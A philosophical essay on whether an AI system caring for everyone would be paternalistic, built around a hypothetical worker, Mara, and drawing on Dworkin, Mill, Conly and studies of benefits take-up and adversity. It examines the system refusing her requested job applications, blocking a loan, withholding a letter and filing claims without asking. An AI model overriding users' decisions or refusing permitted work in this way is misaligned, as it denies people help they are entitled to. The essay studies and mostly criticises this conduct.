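# Paternalism and dependence in a society cared for by an AI system

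## What would the system do, and when is care paternalistic?

Paternalism is interference with a person's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, for their own good. A state that makes motorcyclists wear helmets acts paternalistically, and so does a physician who keeps a serious diagnosis from a patient to spare him worry. Philosophers usually have in mind either the state, which has great power but knows little about any one citizen, or a friend, parent or doctor, who knows one person well but has limited power over her. An AI system that looked after everybody would combine the state's power with the friend's knowledge, and the best-known argument against paternalism depends on nobody having both.

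Suppose a single AI system cared for people worldwide. It would deal with officials on their behalf, block offers that would exploit them, ease their distress and set them tasks meant to extend their abilities. No such system exists, but the assistants people use in 2026 do parts of its work. They explain forms, draft letters, console people late at night and coach learners. Studies of these assistants provide some evidence about those parts, but much less about life under a single system that everyone relies on and that can stop payments, because nobody has lived that way.

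Suppose Mara has run the dispatch desk of a furniture warehouse for eleven years when the owner closes it. Within the hour, the system uses records it already holds to file claims in her name for unemployment benefit and help with the rent, without asking her first. On the third day, she is about to take a short-term loan from a lender who makes most of his money from borrowers who cannot repay on time, and the system blocks the payment. When she cannot sleep that night, the system talks with her until she is calm. It also holds back a sharp letter from her landlord until the morning. A week later, she asks it to write her job applications. It could do this in seconds, but it refuses. It explains that she has not written one for eleven years and will need to be able to, and offers to comment on her drafts instead.

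Most people in her place would probably thank the system for the claims and resent the refusal, even though the refusal takes away nothing she had before. Whether that reaction reflects a real difference between the two depends on what counts as interference.

### Testing the four acts

Many later writers start from Gerald Dworkin's analysis in *Paternalism*, his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On his account, an act or omission is paternalistic toward a person when it interferes with her liberty or autonomy, she has not consented to it, and the only reason for it is a belief that it will improve her welfare or otherwise promote her interests, values or good.

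Liberty concerns the options open to a person, and a locked door reduces it. Autonomy is the capacity to form one's own values and act on them. Besides open options, it requires some accurate information, enough calm to weigh it, and the chance to change one's mind. A lie can damage autonomy without closing any option, because the person who believes it is acting on false information that someone else chose for her. Dworkin accordingly lists lying, and withholding information that a person has a right to, alongside threats of bodily force as clear cases of interference. Autonomy also varies from hour to hour. Mara has more of it at her kitchen table in an ordinary month than at two in the morning with the rent due. The ability to decide is also distinct from the right to decide. With the job applications, the system tries to build up Mara's ability while disregarding what she has decided.

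The blocked loan is the clearest of Mara's four cases. It removes an option she was about to take, and she has not consented unless she once told the system to stop her borrowing in a bad week. The motive is less clear, because the block also thwarts the lender. Dworkin calls paternalism impure when it restricts more people than it protects. A ban on making cigarettes restricts manufacturers for the sake of smokers, and he still counts it as paternalism because informed smokers accept the risk. But the system might have a reason unrelated to Mara's welfare. The legal philosopher Seana Shiffrin argues that a judge may decline to enforce a grossly one-sided contract because she is unwilling to help one party exploit another, whatever she thinks of the weaker party's judgment. The system could give the same reason for blocking payments that pass through it. But if it would also stop a fair loan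 from an honest bank because Mara could not afford it, then it is acting for her good, and the block is paternalistic.

Calming talk does not interfere with anything as long as Mara can end it. But the letter is hers and concerns her home, and the system withholds it only to spare her a bad night. Dworkin gives a similar example, in which a physician tells a widow that her drowned husband died at once when in fact he died horribly. Withholding the letter and lying to the widow both meet all three conditions for paternalism. A seven-hour delay is paternalistic even though it does Mara little harm. A two-week delay is worse because she could lose the chance to reply.

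It is hard to find any interference in the benefit claims, which bring Mara money and seem to take nothing away. Dworkin hesitates over a similar case, in which a father thinks one of his children is bad with money and leaves that child's share to another, to spend in the first child's interests. The first child had no legal claim to the inheritance, so it is hard to say what the father has interfered with. But a benefit claim also discloses Mara's affairs to an office and may commit her to duties, such as reporting on her search for work. Some people would rather live on their savings, and if Mara is one of them, the system has made a decision that was hers to make. Either way, it acted without her consent. Dworkin distinguishes this from acting against her consent, and a person who does not know what someone is doing on her behalf has not agreed to it. Whether the claims were paternalistic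 therefore depends on what Mara would have preferred, which the system could have learned by asking her one question.

The refusal may still be paternalistic, even though Mara remains free to write her own applications and declining a favour does not usually interfere with anyone. *On the Normative Connection between Paternalism and Rights* (Sheintul, 2022) discusses a case from the philosopher Daniel Groll that suggests why. Fatima is losing her hearing to loud concerts and ignores her doctors. She can get to the next concert only in Rob's car, so Rob hides his keys. The car is his, and nobody would call him paternalistic if he were trying to save petrol, but he is trying to save her hearing. Sheintul's definition, which draws on Shiffrin and on George Tsai, fits Rob fairly easily. On her account, a person acts paternalistically when she takes over a matter within someone else's sphere of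 legitimate agency, out of distrust of that person's agency and concern for their good. One way of taking over is to ignore what that person has decided.

Whether Mara spends the spring learning to write applications seems to be her own business, and the system knows what she has decided and disregards it. How much this matters depends on who else would help. If a neighbour refused, Mara could ask another, but a refusal by the only possible helper works much like a ban on help. A perfectionist, who thinks that developing human capacities is good for a person whether or not she wants it, might defend the refusal on that ground, but it would be no less paternalistic.

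### Uninformed choices and mistaken aims

Philosophers have two main ways of distinguishing the kinds of paternalism that are easier to accept. The first is based on the state of the person choosing. Soft paternalists would interfere only when a choice is uninformed or not voluntary. In a famous example, a man is about to walk onto a damaged bridge, and a bystander can't warn him because they share no language. If she is a soft paternalist, she holds him back just long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, even to kill himself, she lets him go. A hard paternalist may keep holding him back.

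Under soft paternalism, the system would delay Mara's loan for an hour, show her what she would owe in six months, ask whether she still wanted the money, and release it if she did. In this case, the system blocks the loan instead, so it has either judged that no explanation could make her choice voluntary or adopted hard paternalism.

Telling those apart is difficult. The American philosopher Sarah Conly, whose *Against Autonomy* is the fullest defence of coercive paternalism, points out that people usually only half-know the relevant facts. A motorcyclist without a helmet may be able to recite the risk without ever having imagined life after a head injury. He is informed if knowing the bare facts is enough, but if people must also appreciate those facts, a soft paternalist can overrule nearly anybody. Mara has read the interest rate, but it is the end of her worst week in years, and she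 and the system could disagree in good faith about whether she has taken it in.

The other distinction is between what Dworkin calls weak and strong paternalism. A weak paternalist corrects only a person's means. If she prefers safety to convenience, he may make her wear a seatbelt. A strong paternalist will also override her ends, and will make a rider wear a helmet even if she sincerely prefers the wind in her hair. Suppose Mara wants the loan to keep her flat, but on any sensible forecast the repayments will make her lose the flat by autumn. Blocking the loan corrects her means. If she instead wants the loan to fly to her sister's wedding, and accepts that she will have a bad year as a result, the system can block it only by deciding that solvency should matter more to her than the wedding.

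Ben-Moshe (2023), in *Internal and External Paternalism*, draws the boundary slightly differently, according to whether the person is mistaken by a standard internal to her own evaluative outlook or by one from outside it. He counts her "true" or "ideal" self as part of her outlook. This gives the interferer a lot of latitude, because a system that speaks for Mara as she would be if she were rested and solvent can present many changes to her ends as corrections she would make herself.

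### What might be wrong with it

John Stuart Mill makes the classic case against paternalism in *On Liberty* (1859). When an adult's conduct affects nobody else's interests, he allows others to advise her, plead with her and even press unsolicited advice on her, but not to constrain her. His main reason is that others are likely to misjudge what is good for her. She cares more about her own well-being than anyone else does, except perhaps those closest to her, and she knows her own feelings and circumstances better than any outsider can. Society has to rely on general presumptions, which may be false and which, even if true, it is as likely as not to misapply to her. Mill thinks the strongest argument is that when the public interferes, it will probably do so wrongly and in the wrong place, because it mostly goes by its own dislikes.

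The protection does not extend to conduct that breaks a definite obligation to another person, which Mill places under morality or law. If Mara has a daughter whose home depends on the rent, for example, the loan is no longer Mara's concern alone. Mill's objections to paternalism also go beyond error. Cholbi (2016) observes that some of his remarks suggest that paternalism attacks a person's liberty to act as she desires, while others suggest that compulsion and control are the wrong means of moving people, even toward something desirable. Withholding the letter is objectionable more for the second reason than for the first.

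Another argument is that paternalism is wrong because it insults people. The political philosopher Jonathan Quong holds that it treats an adult as though she could not, at least for the moment, pursue her own good effectively, and that this slights her standing as a free and equal citizen. He thinks a large benefit may justify the slight, but the slight always counts against the act. He adds that paternalists often don't apply the same low opinion to themselves. Shiffrin puts more emphasis on the paternalist substituting his own judgment or agency for the other person's, on a matter that is hers to control, because he thinks his is better.

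A closely related view is that paternalism is wrong because it takes over a person's agency. Groll thinks each competent adult has a right to be the only one who acts purely or chiefly for that adult's good. Sheintul objects that a colleague who buys a man a birthday book to please him would then infringe his right, and would owe him an apology or need his waiver. She argues that if hard paternalism infringes any right, it is a right against other people taking over the legitimate exercise of one's agency. The colleague takes over nothing, unless the man has told her that he dislikes reading and wants no books.

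Jonathan Parry, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, published another account of this kind in 2026. According to LSE's notice of the paper, *Why Paternalism Is Wrong (When It Is Wrong)* (2026), competent people have a right to control how others may use their good, and this right has the same structure as their right to control the use of their bodies or property. Parry (2024) argued in a talk with the same title that once a person rejects a benefit, nobody may cite it to justify what they do to her. The talk concerns benefits forced on someone against her will, whereas the 2026 notice describes benefiting people without adequately consulting their will, which is broad enough to include people who were never asked and so to cover the claims that the system filed in silence.

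Behavioural research has encouraged defenders of paternalism. *Paternalism after behavioral economics* (Sunstein, 2026) sorts the field into coercive paternalists, libertarian paternalists and antipaternalists. Libertarian paternalists like Sunstein leave every option open and rely on warnings, defaults and, more recently, AI systems that recommend or preselect options, which he calls choice engines. Conly thinks this is too little. She argues that people respect autonomy because they assume each adult is well equipped to run her own life, and that psychologists have ample evidence that this is false in many situations. If a stranger is about to drink antifreeze because he is sure it is a sports drink, a bystander will grab his arm even after he has refused to believe the warning. Conly holds that smoking, overeating and ruinous debt are in essence the same, because people defeat their own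 goals through errors in thinking that education does not cure. She would ban cigarettes and have the law control how much debt people can take on, so she would have little objection to how the system handles Mara's loan.

Conly's only test is whether an intervention gives people more than it takes from them, counting the resentment of those it affects. The test comes with two restraints: the goals must be the person's own, and an elected government must make the rules, because everyone reasons imperfectly and so no group has a right to rule the rest. An AI system might not share these faults, in which case Conly's reason for trusting the lawmaker would not apply to it. Even a well-meaning system could dominate people by having the power to interfere with them at will.

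Dworkin criticised Conly's *Against Autonomy* in a review for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. Conly treats liberty as one good among several, which can be traded against health or savings. Dworkin reads Mill as making liberty part of what a good human life consists in. The person Mill admires observes, reasons, decides and keeps firmly to the decision, and someone who reached the same place by guidance alone would have missed what gives such a life its worth. Mill says a person's own way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode". Conly argues that even an admirer of liberty should sometimes curtail it to get more of it later. Dworkin responds that nearly all her examples give up liberty for health or long life, and that one can honour a value without trying to produce as much of it as possible.

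### If the system really does know better

Suppose the system predicts the results of each of Mara's options better than she can, and weighs those results as she would when thinking most clearly.

Most of the argument from error then no longer applies. Mill imagined a public that judges a person from outside, by rough rules and its own tastes, whereas the system works from years of Mara's own accounts and messages. But a bad system could claim to know better as confidently as a good one, and Mara, who we are assuming judges these matters worse, would have trouble telling them apart. Running her own life may also be part of what is "good for her". If so, an accurate system must count a loss every time it overrules her, and it will overrule her less often than a system that counts only money and sleep. As Dworkin points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, once a person's good includes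 respect for her as an independent agent, facts about health and income cannot by themselves show that interference left her better off.

The argument from insult partly survives. Conly replies that an accurate estimate of someone's abilities isn't disrespectful, and this seems right as far as it goes, since equal moral standing doesn't depend on equal skill with money. Quong's complaint that the paternalist exempts himself also fits a machine badly. A brother-in-law who lectures Mara about debt while hiding his own is setting himself above an equal, but the system has no finances of its own to manage, and few people feel humiliated when a calculator is better than they are at arithmetic. The people who build and run the system do have their own finances to manage, however, and they could well come to look down on the people it corrects.

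Judging each person individually creates a problem even when the judgments are right. Quong thinks that a friend can justify paternalism more easily than a state can, because the friend acts on detailed knowledge while the law treats everyone alike. By that standard the system does well. But a law that caps interest rates implies no judgment about Mara in particular, while a system that blocks her loan and allows her neighbour's singles her out. If landlords and employers learn of it, her standing with them may fall, even if the judgment was correct. Shiffrin's complaint holds up better than Quong's here because it never required the judgment to be false. Mara can admit that the system judges better than she does without admitting that it may decide for her.

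A system's superior knowledge does not weaken the argument from takeover, because that argument does not depend on people deciding well. Doctors generally know better than patients which treatment will succeed, yet a competent patient may refuse it. Dworkin mentions Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse blood and cancer patients who refuse chemotherapy to keep their fertility, and he doubts that a consequentialist can justify so firm a right. Conly could answer that such patients have ends that outrank health, and that doctors are apt to misjudge those ends. But this answer bases the right on the risk of error, so patients would lose it if their doctor made no errors. Anyone who thinks a patient should be free to refuse even that doctor has a reason that Conly's cost-benefit test does not supply.

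Under Parry's version, we assess each act in Mara's case separately, setting aside any benefit she has rejected and considering the reasons that remain. The block on the loan may still be justified by the lender's exploitation or a daughter's needs. The refusal to write her applications is one of the hardest acts to defend, even though it took nothing from her. Mara has said that she does not want the lesson, and without her own improvement as a reason, the system has hardly any reason left to refuse, since writing them would take it almost no effort. One can reply that refusing a favour needs no justification, but this is much less plausible for the only helper there is than for a neighbour.

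None of this makes the argument from takeover decisive. Sheintul treats the right as pro tanto, so exceptional circumstances can outweigh it, and she leaves open whether competent adults have it at all. It protects the choices of people who are competent when they choose, so it permits a soft paternalist's pause while Mara is panicking. It also gives way to consent. Contractualists, who justify interference by what people would agree to if they were well informed and suitably motivated, defend short interventions against suicide because everyone knows how depression can strike. The system would not have to guess what Mara would agree to. It could ask her in an ordinary month whether to stop loans of this kind, and if she said yes, stopping one would not be paternalism so long as she stood by her answer. If she took it back with the lender's form open in front of her, the system would have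 to choose between two of her own decisions, and knowing which would leave her better off would not settle which has authority.

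## Which hardships should people be spared?

Mara could tell the system, in an ordinary month, to spare her whatever trouble it can. Her consent would answer most of the complaints about paternalism, but she would still want to know what she was giving up. Some trouble just takes up an afternoon, while other trouble teaches her something or makes later hardship easier to bear. In Mara's first week out of work, the system dealt with offices for her, kept her away from a predatory lender and talked her through a bad night. These three cases differ in what she might have gained by facing them herself and in how good the evidence is.

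### Dealing with offices

Researchers call the difficulty of dealing with public offices "administrative burden". *Administrative Burden* (Moynihan, Herd and Harvey, 2014) divides it into learning, compliance and psychological costs. Learning costs are the work of finding out that a benefit exists, whether one qualifies and how to apply. Compliance costs are the forms, supporting documents and renewals. Psychological costs include the stigma of claiming, the stress of the process and the feeling of having lost control of one's affairs. Without the system, Mara would have to discover that help with the rent exists, get payslips from a firm that has just closed, and explain her savings to a stranger.

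Burdens like these keep many people from money they are legally entitled to. Moynihan and colleagues collected American estimates, most of them from the 2000s. Nearly everyone entitled to Social Security received it, compared with about two-thirds of those entitled to food benefits and 30 to 60 per cent of those entitled to unemployment insurance. Part of the gap arises because people don't know about the benefits. Surveys found that 43 per cent of those eligible for the Earned Income Tax Credit, which tops up low wages, did not know about it.

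Small changes can greatly increase the number of people who claim a benefit. The American tax authority writes to people who seem to qualify for the credit, and Moynihan and colleagues report that its reminders increase take-up by 41 per cent among those who had not claimed at first. In a field experiment by Bhargava and Manoli, a further reminder brought in still more eligible claims. Letters worked better when they were simple and when they included basic information about the benefit.

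Hoxby and Turner tested something closer to what the system does for Mara. They gave students a packet that listed colleges suited to their school results, showed what each would really cost a family on a given income, and included a voucher for free applications. Low-income students who received the packet were 46 per cent more likely to attend a selective college than those in a control group. Because the packet combined information with free applications, the experiment cannot show which had the larger effect. But students in the control group could learn by working out the prices themselves, and fewer of them attended selective colleges.

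People who already receive one benefit are more likely to claim others, and Moynihan and colleagues suggest that applying for one teaches people about the rest. That knowledge is useful, but people can get it without struggling with a form. Trade unions and tax preparers also raise take-up by telling people what they can claim, and the system could tell Mara in two minutes. Claimants also learn how the state regards them, but nobody needs to spend an afternoon learning that an office distrusts them, as people do when it demands the sort of evidence normally reserved for criminal suspects.

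Some people choose not to claim benefits, though, and the system should not treat every unclaimed benefit as an obstacle to clear. In one survey of people who probably qualified for food stamps but did not receive them, 27 per cent said they would not apply. Many of them did not want others to see them shopping with the stamps, and a payment that looks like any other would meet that objection. Many also did not want to depend on what they saw as government handouts. Improving the application form would not meet this second objection, because it is about how they want to live.

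Some burdens also have a purpose. An office has to check that a claimant exists and has lost her job, to protect the people who pay for the benefit. Moynihan and colleagues accept this, but they argue that politicians often choose how heavy a burden will be, and can do so without attracting much notice because a change to a form looks like a technical matter. In Wisconsin, the burden of claiming Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, rose and fell with the political philosophies of three successive governors. A system that removed such burdens everywhere would undo deliberate decisions, but this seems to me a weak reason to keep them. A legislature that wants fewer people to receive a benefit can narrow the rules in public, where voters can judge it.

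AI agents could take over much of this work. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, describe how an agent can reduce each kind of cost. It can lower learning costs by putting the rules into plain language and checking a person's records against them. It can lower compliance costs by filling in forms, attaching documents and tracking deadlines. It can also phone about a late decision, so that the claimant does not have to explain herself to yet another official.

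People have so far used AI more modestly than this. Schmitz and colleagues looked for surges in demand for public services across 12 countries. From 2,288 candidate services, they kept 84 cases in which officials or a reputable outside source attributed the surge to AI. In 87 per cent of these cases, people had used language models to write legally sophisticated text, and they almost always handled the rest of the process themselves. The researchers found no sign yet of agents working through official websites on their own. They also warn that their method cannot show that AI caused any of the surges, since demand rises for many reasons.

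Most of the firmer results concern the offices that handle applications. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (Marques, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) describes two government schemes, one for companies expanding abroad and one for households that had paid for energy-saving improvements. AI-assisted review shortened the evaluation by more than two months overall. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a paper on American food benefits, mentions a randomised trial in which a chatbot helped caseworkers answer factual questions, provided that the chatbot was accurate. Faster and better-informed offices are good for claimants, but these results do not show what happens to a person whose AI agent makes all her claims. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) describes agentic systems in government as still at an early stage. Its example is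 Bürokratt, an Estonian chatbot that its developers hope to turn into a single point of contact for the agents of many public agencies.

If everyone had such help, public offices would have more work. Some German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, largely blame AI for a 55 per cent rise in cases in 2025, and some of the letters they received ran to more than 4,000 pages. Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that these claimants were more likely to win. Governments can respond by making the process harder again. Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests, and in 14 of the 84 cases a government had already added some kind of obstacle. Fees and compulsory appointments deter poor people most, so such measures could do the most harm to the people AI had helped most.

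Benefit budgets are a further constraint. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions bases them on past take-up, so it plans for some entitled people not to claim. A system that claimed for all of them at once would force the government to find more money or pay each person less. Schmitz and colleagues think it is better to redesign services in advance, for example by paying some benefits without an application. In Mara's case, the system already holds the records the office needs, and once the office can check them directly, neither she nor the system needs to fill in the form.

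### Cheats and bad bargains

Suppose a man posing as the landlord's agent sends Mara new bank details for the rent. She authorises the payment and the system stops it. This isn't paternalistic, even though it prevents something she was about to do, because she had decided to pay her landlord and this payment would not have done that. She agreed only to the transaction she believed she was making, so the impostor cannot treat her agreement as covering a different one, and he has no claim to money he gets by lying. The system protects her plan from him, much as a passer-by would by stopping a pickpocket.

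All of this assumes that the system has identified the fraud correctly, and rare events are hard to identify. Suppose that one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, and that a detector catches 95 per cent of frauds and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest payments. Out of 100,000 payments, it would stop 95 frauds and 999 honest payments, so more than nine in ten of the payments it stopped would be honest. These figures are invented, but any detector of rare events has this problem unless its false alarms are rarer still. The sensible response to a suspicious payment is therefore to hold it and ask the payer. Mara can then ring her landlord to check the new details, which takes ten minutes if they are genuine.

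Some people no doubt learn from being cheated, but the cheat decides how much they lose, and he takes whatever they have. Mara could become just as wary by looking at the forged message afterwards, with her rent still in her account.

Some fraud victims insist on paying even after they have seen the evidence. Suppose a widower sends money every month to a woman he has met only in letters. The system shows him that her photographs belong to somebody else, but he does not believe it. He is still acting on a false belief, so a soft paternalist may keep holding the payment, although the longer the hold lasts, the more it looks as if the system treats him as deceived merely because he disagrees. Now suppose he says that he has suspected the truth for months, that the letters are the best part of his week, and that he is willing to pay for them. The money would still go to a swindler, but the widower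 now knows what he is buying. The swindler may still deserve punishment, and the system may refuse to help the swindler collect. But if the system stops the widower for his own good, it is overruling his informed choice.

Mara's loan is more like this last case than the forged bank details, because the lender hasn't lied to her. Suppose he lends her 400 for a month for a fee of 60, and she can renew for the same fee. If she renews until she has paid six fees, she will have spent 360 and still owe 400. If her benefit arrives in three weeks, she will pay 460 once and keep her flat. Whether the loan ruins her depends largely on when the benefit arrives, which the system can find out more easily than she can.

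Exploitation is hard to prevent because an exploited person can be better off with the bargain than without it. The lender profits because Mara has no better option. Blocking the loan would remove his profit, but it wouldn't give her a better option, and she might lose the flat sooner. The system would protect her better by finding her a cheaper loan or getting the landlord to wait until her benefit comes. She would then have little reason to take the bad loan, and the system would hardly need to forbid it.

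There can be good reasons to forbid a bargain even when nobody's judgment is poor. If one applicant for a flat offers six months' rent in advance, the others have to match the offer or lose the flat. Before long every landlord expects it, and the applicants as a group are no nearer to being housed. A ban frees them from paying in advance, which none of them could refuse to do alone without risking the flat. It doesn't overrule the applicants who would welcome it, but it does overrule the applicant with savings and poor references, who could compete only by offering the advance. Protecting people from one another's desperation is not paternalistic, but it leaves some people worse off, and the system would have to take their losses into account.

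Bad procedures can also lead people into bad bargains. Schmitz and colleagues describe firms that pursue people's claims, such as compensation for delayed flights, in exchange for a share of the money. Some now advertise their use of AI. In the Netherlands, the authorities faced a surge of objections to official property valuations, and a reform stopped such firms from collecting fees on certain requests. A customer who knows she could claim for free may still gladly pay a firm to avoid the paperwork. If the paperwork were eliminated, she would have little reason to hire the firm, and nobody would have to decide whether hiring it was wise.

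### Grief, worry and bad nights

Distress is different because many people believe that some of it does them good. The best-known evidence for this belief is *Whatever Does Not Kill Us* (2010), for which Seery, Holman and Silver surveyed 2,398 American adults who closely resembled the national population. They asked whether each person had ever experienced any of 37 kinds of bad event, from a parent's death to a serious fire, and counted up to four instances of each. In later surveys they measured general distress, difficulty with work and social life, life satisfaction, and symptoms of post-traumatic stress related to the attacks of 11 September 2001.

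Overall, people who had been through more adversity did worse. But people who had been through some did better on all four measures than either those who had been through a great deal or the 8 per cent who reported none. Those who had been through two to four events tended to do best.

The size of the advantage can be worked out from the coefficients. For satisfaction with life, the fitted curve is

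*S* = 0.340*x* − 0.100*x*²

where *x* is the amount of lifetime adversity, on a scale that compresses the extreme counts, and *S* is the difference in satisfaction from a person with no adversity. Both are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people differ. The curve peaks at *x* = 1.7, where *S* is 0.29. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person at the peak is more satisfied than about 61 per cent of people who have had no adversity. The same calculation gives an advantage of only 0.13 for general distress. When Seery and colleagues repeated the analysis without compressing the scales, the initial improvement in distress was no longer statistically significant, though it was for the other three measures.

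They also tested whether earlier adversity makes new trouble less distressing. They counted the bad events of the previous six months and measured distress afterwards, adjusting for each person's earlier distress. Among people with no earlier adversity, an extra standard deviation of recent trouble was associated with 0.27 of a standard deviation more distress. The figure was 0.12 at a high level of earlier adversity and, according to the fitted model, almost zero at a level in between. This result is more interesting for a system that shelters people, because it concerns how well they cope with later trouble.

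Yet even if the curve is right, it gives little reason to withhold comfort from most adults. In this sample, 1,651 people, or 69 per cent, had already been through five or more events, which is above the range linked to the best scores. Bereavements made up about 40 per cent of the events they reported, and no system could prevent all bereavement or would need to arrange more of it. The finding matters chiefly for people who have been sheltered from almost all hardship. They are a small minority today, but a system that had looked after people since childhood might produce many more of them.

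Nobody assigned misfortune at random, so the study cannot show that adversity caused the difference, as Seery and colleagues acknowledge. They did rule out some other explanations. People with no adversity were not noticeably younger or more isolated than people with a little, and the curve remained after adjustment for income, health and personality. But a survey panel leaves out people whom misfortune has killed or made too ill to take part, which could make adversity seem to leave people tougher than it does.

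Later studies disagree about whether moderate adversity toughens people. *Interactions of the CSF3R polymorphism and early stress on future orientation* reads the research as largely supporting a curve in which people with moderate adversity do best, and cites work on breast cancer survivors and other groups. *Sense of Coherence and Stress-Related Resilience* tested for a benefit from moderate adversity and found none. *Sensitization or inoculation* used two large American samples to test whether early adversity changes the link between later stress and personality. Most of its tests found no effect. One found that chronic stress was most closely tied to neuroticism, a tendency toward anxiety and low mood, in people with moderate early adversity, the reverse of what the toughening theory predicts. *Strength-based steeling effects in cascades of parenting adversity* describes the evidence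 from families as mixed. In one study it reviews, adolescents whose parents were under moderate stress had the least emotional distress at the time, but the pattern did not hold for later distress.

*Assessing the relationship between psychosocial stressors and psychiatric resilience* (Fernandez, Choi and colleagues, 2020) provides an unusually direct test of whether coping with hardship toughens people. It used interviews with 1,160 Chileans in 2003 and again in 2011, a year after one of the most powerful earthquakes on record struck their region. It excluded anyone who had already had depression or post-traumatic stress disorder at the start, so the people who remained had apparently coped with their earlier troubles. Coping does not seem to have toughened them. Each additional stressful event reported in 2003 raised the odds of post-traumatic stress disorder after the earthquake by 21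 per cent and the odds of depression by 16 per cent. People with four or more such events had 2.77 times the odds of post-traumatic stress disorder of people with none. Having lived through an earlier disaster did not significantly change the odds of post-traumatic stress disorder.

The Chilean result does not quite contradict the American one. The 2003 interview asked about stressful events in the previous six months, so a person who reported none could have had a hard life before that. Seery and colleagues compared people who had a few misfortunes in a lifetime with people who had none. *The accumulation of adverse life events across the life course* (Hirch, 2026) does not quite contradict the American result either. It covered 5,064 people in England, most of them over 50, and found that those who had been through more kinds of adverse event had more depressive symptoms and a lower quality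 of life. The association was stronger in women. Seery's sample shows the same overall trend, and the dispute is about the people with the least adversity, of whom there are few to study.

The researchers who found a benefit do not think suffering itself produces it. Seery and colleagues draw on the psychologist Richard Dienstbier's theory that stress toughens people when it is limited and they have time to recover. Control also seems to matter. Infant monkeys that could control the delivery of their own food and water later showed less fear and explored more than monkeys that could not. In another study, young adults who had experienced some stress at work as teenagers coped better with stressful jobs than those who had experienced little. Unemployment does not seem to work this way, which is a reason to doubt that losing her job will toughen Mara. A second divorce lowers people's satisfaction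 with life less than a first, but each further spell of unemployment lowers it more.

Avoidance can do harm even when the danger is slight. Suppose a boy is afraid of dogs, and his father crosses the road with him whenever one appears. The boy feels better at once, but he never finds out that the dog would have walked past him, and his relief leads him to believe that crossing the road kept him safe. Therapists usually treat such fears by helping the child stay near a quiet dog at a distance he can bear, and then a little nearer. The father can hold his hand throughout, as long as he stops helping him avoid the dog.

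Holding back the landlord's letter for one night does Mara little harm, but if the system held back every upsetting letter, she might come to dread opening any of them, and she would never learn that she can read one and still get through the evening. Because this harm would come from repeated delays, looking at any one of them would not reveal it. Mara is also an adult, so even a therapist who was sure that she should read her letters would need her agreement before making that part of her treatment.

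### What to say to someone in distress

Talking to Mara at night does not help her avoid anything unless the conversation turns to something she wants to do about her distress. *Adaptive Capitulation* (Lee, 2026) examined how three commercial chatbots respond when that happens. In the script, a user writes that the day felt like dying and asks for help to keep going, then complains that people treat a thirty-year-old as past their prime. The last message asks for one of three ways out: a luxury item that would impress people, somewhere to meet a famous partner, or a way to lose weight, perhaps with appetite suppressants and cosmetic surgery. Lee ran each version 100 times on each of Claude 4.6, GPT 5.4 and Grok 4.1, for a total of 900 sessions.

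In nearly all their answers, the chatbots told the user that the bag, the partner or the new body would not cure the distress. Claude did not help with the purchase or remedy in any of its 300 sessions. GPT helped in 274 and Grok in 296, usually right after explaining why the purchase or remedy would not work. For example, Grok warned that a designer bag would not make anyone impressive and then recommended some. Lee worries that an unhappy user will ignore the warning and use the recommendations. But Lee also criticises Claude for withholding all help, because this assumes that the user has no legitimate reason to want what she asked for.

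No real users took part, so the experiment cannot show which answers leave people better off. Lee also set the models to vary their wording as little as possible, so 100 runs of one script are much less informative than 100 different conversations. The results do show that companies have settled the question differently, and that the answer a distressed person gets can depend on which chatbot she opens. Lee proposes that chatbots give the help and add one brief remark suggesting another way to see the problem. Nobody has tested whether such a remark changes what people do.

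The three requests probably call for different treatment. Surgery is hard to undo, so it makes sense to suggest that someone in acute distress wait and see a doctor, as Claude did. A handbag can be returned, so refusing to discuss it protects the user from very little, and it signals to her that her wishes stop counting when she is sad. Today she can at least switch to another chatbot, which she could not do if a single system served the whole world.

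### Useful and useless hardship

A workable rule is that the system should remove a hardship that teaches a person nothing useful or exists only for somebody else's gain. Hunting for payslips from a closed firm teaches Mara nothing useful, and the forged bank details benefit only the impostor. Some burdens, such as checks on entitlement, protect other people. The system can carry out these checks and spare Mara the work, but it should ask her first.

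It is harder to decide whether to spare people hardship that builds a usable ability, partly because the system itself affects which abilities are usable. If the system will always read the letters and calm the nights, Mara hardly needs to be able to do either, and the rule would let it take over everything. The better test is which abilities she would need if the system failed or if she wanted to manage without it.

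The research cannot show how much difficulty that requires. None of the adversity studies assigned hardship at random, and they report averages. Whether a month of worry strengthens or harms a person may depend on her health, her money and what else has happened to her that year. A system that knew Mara well could make a better guess than one based on a survey, but it would still be guessing, because her ability to cope shows only when the next trouble comes.

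Writing job applications is one of these harder cases. It is tedious and sometimes humiliating, and Mara has asked the system to spare her from it, but doing it would teach her a skill she is likely to need again.

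## Is pushing people to grow paternalistic too?

Mara wants the system to write her job applications so that she doesn't have to spend the spring learning to write them again. Leaving the writing to her could be paternalistic, even though people who worry about paternalism usually ask institutions to let adults choose and act for themselves. Sunstein (2014), in *Requiring Active Choosing is a Form of Paternalism*, argues that making people choose is often paternalistic because some people choose not to choose. They are busy, afraid of making a mistake, or unwilling to blame themselves later, and they would rather have a specialist pick their pension plan. An employer who makes them pick one anyway, because he thinks picking is good for them, overrides a decision they have made about their own lives.

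Mill's main argument against paternalism applies to these people too. If an adult knows her own circumstances best, she should also know which decisions are worth her time. She can get this wrong, because learning takes effort now while its benefits come later, and people often give too much weight to the present. But Sunstein sees no general reason to think that people misjudge this choice more than other choices. Since most people are overconfident, someone who admits that another person would choose better may well be right.

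Mara has made the same kind of decision about who should do the work, although writing a letter isn't quite the same as choosing a pension.

### Declining and withholding

Sunstein thinks that whether it is paternalistic to require people to choose depends on the reason for the requirement. An employer who makes new staff choose a retirement plan for their own good is being paternalistic, but a licensing office that makes drivers say whether they will donate their organs is not, because it is acting for the patients who need them. The same test applies to ordinary shopping. There are many reasons to have shoppers choose their own shoes, but it is paternalistic to defend the requirement on the grounds that choosing makes people independent and enterprising.

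The system could turn Mara down because the employer asked for each applicant's own words, and writing her letter would help her mislead him. It could also refuse everyone, because employers would stop reading letters if machines wrote them all. Neither reason is paternalistic, because both concern other people. But the system told Mara it refused because she will need to be able to write an application herself, and that is paternalistic.

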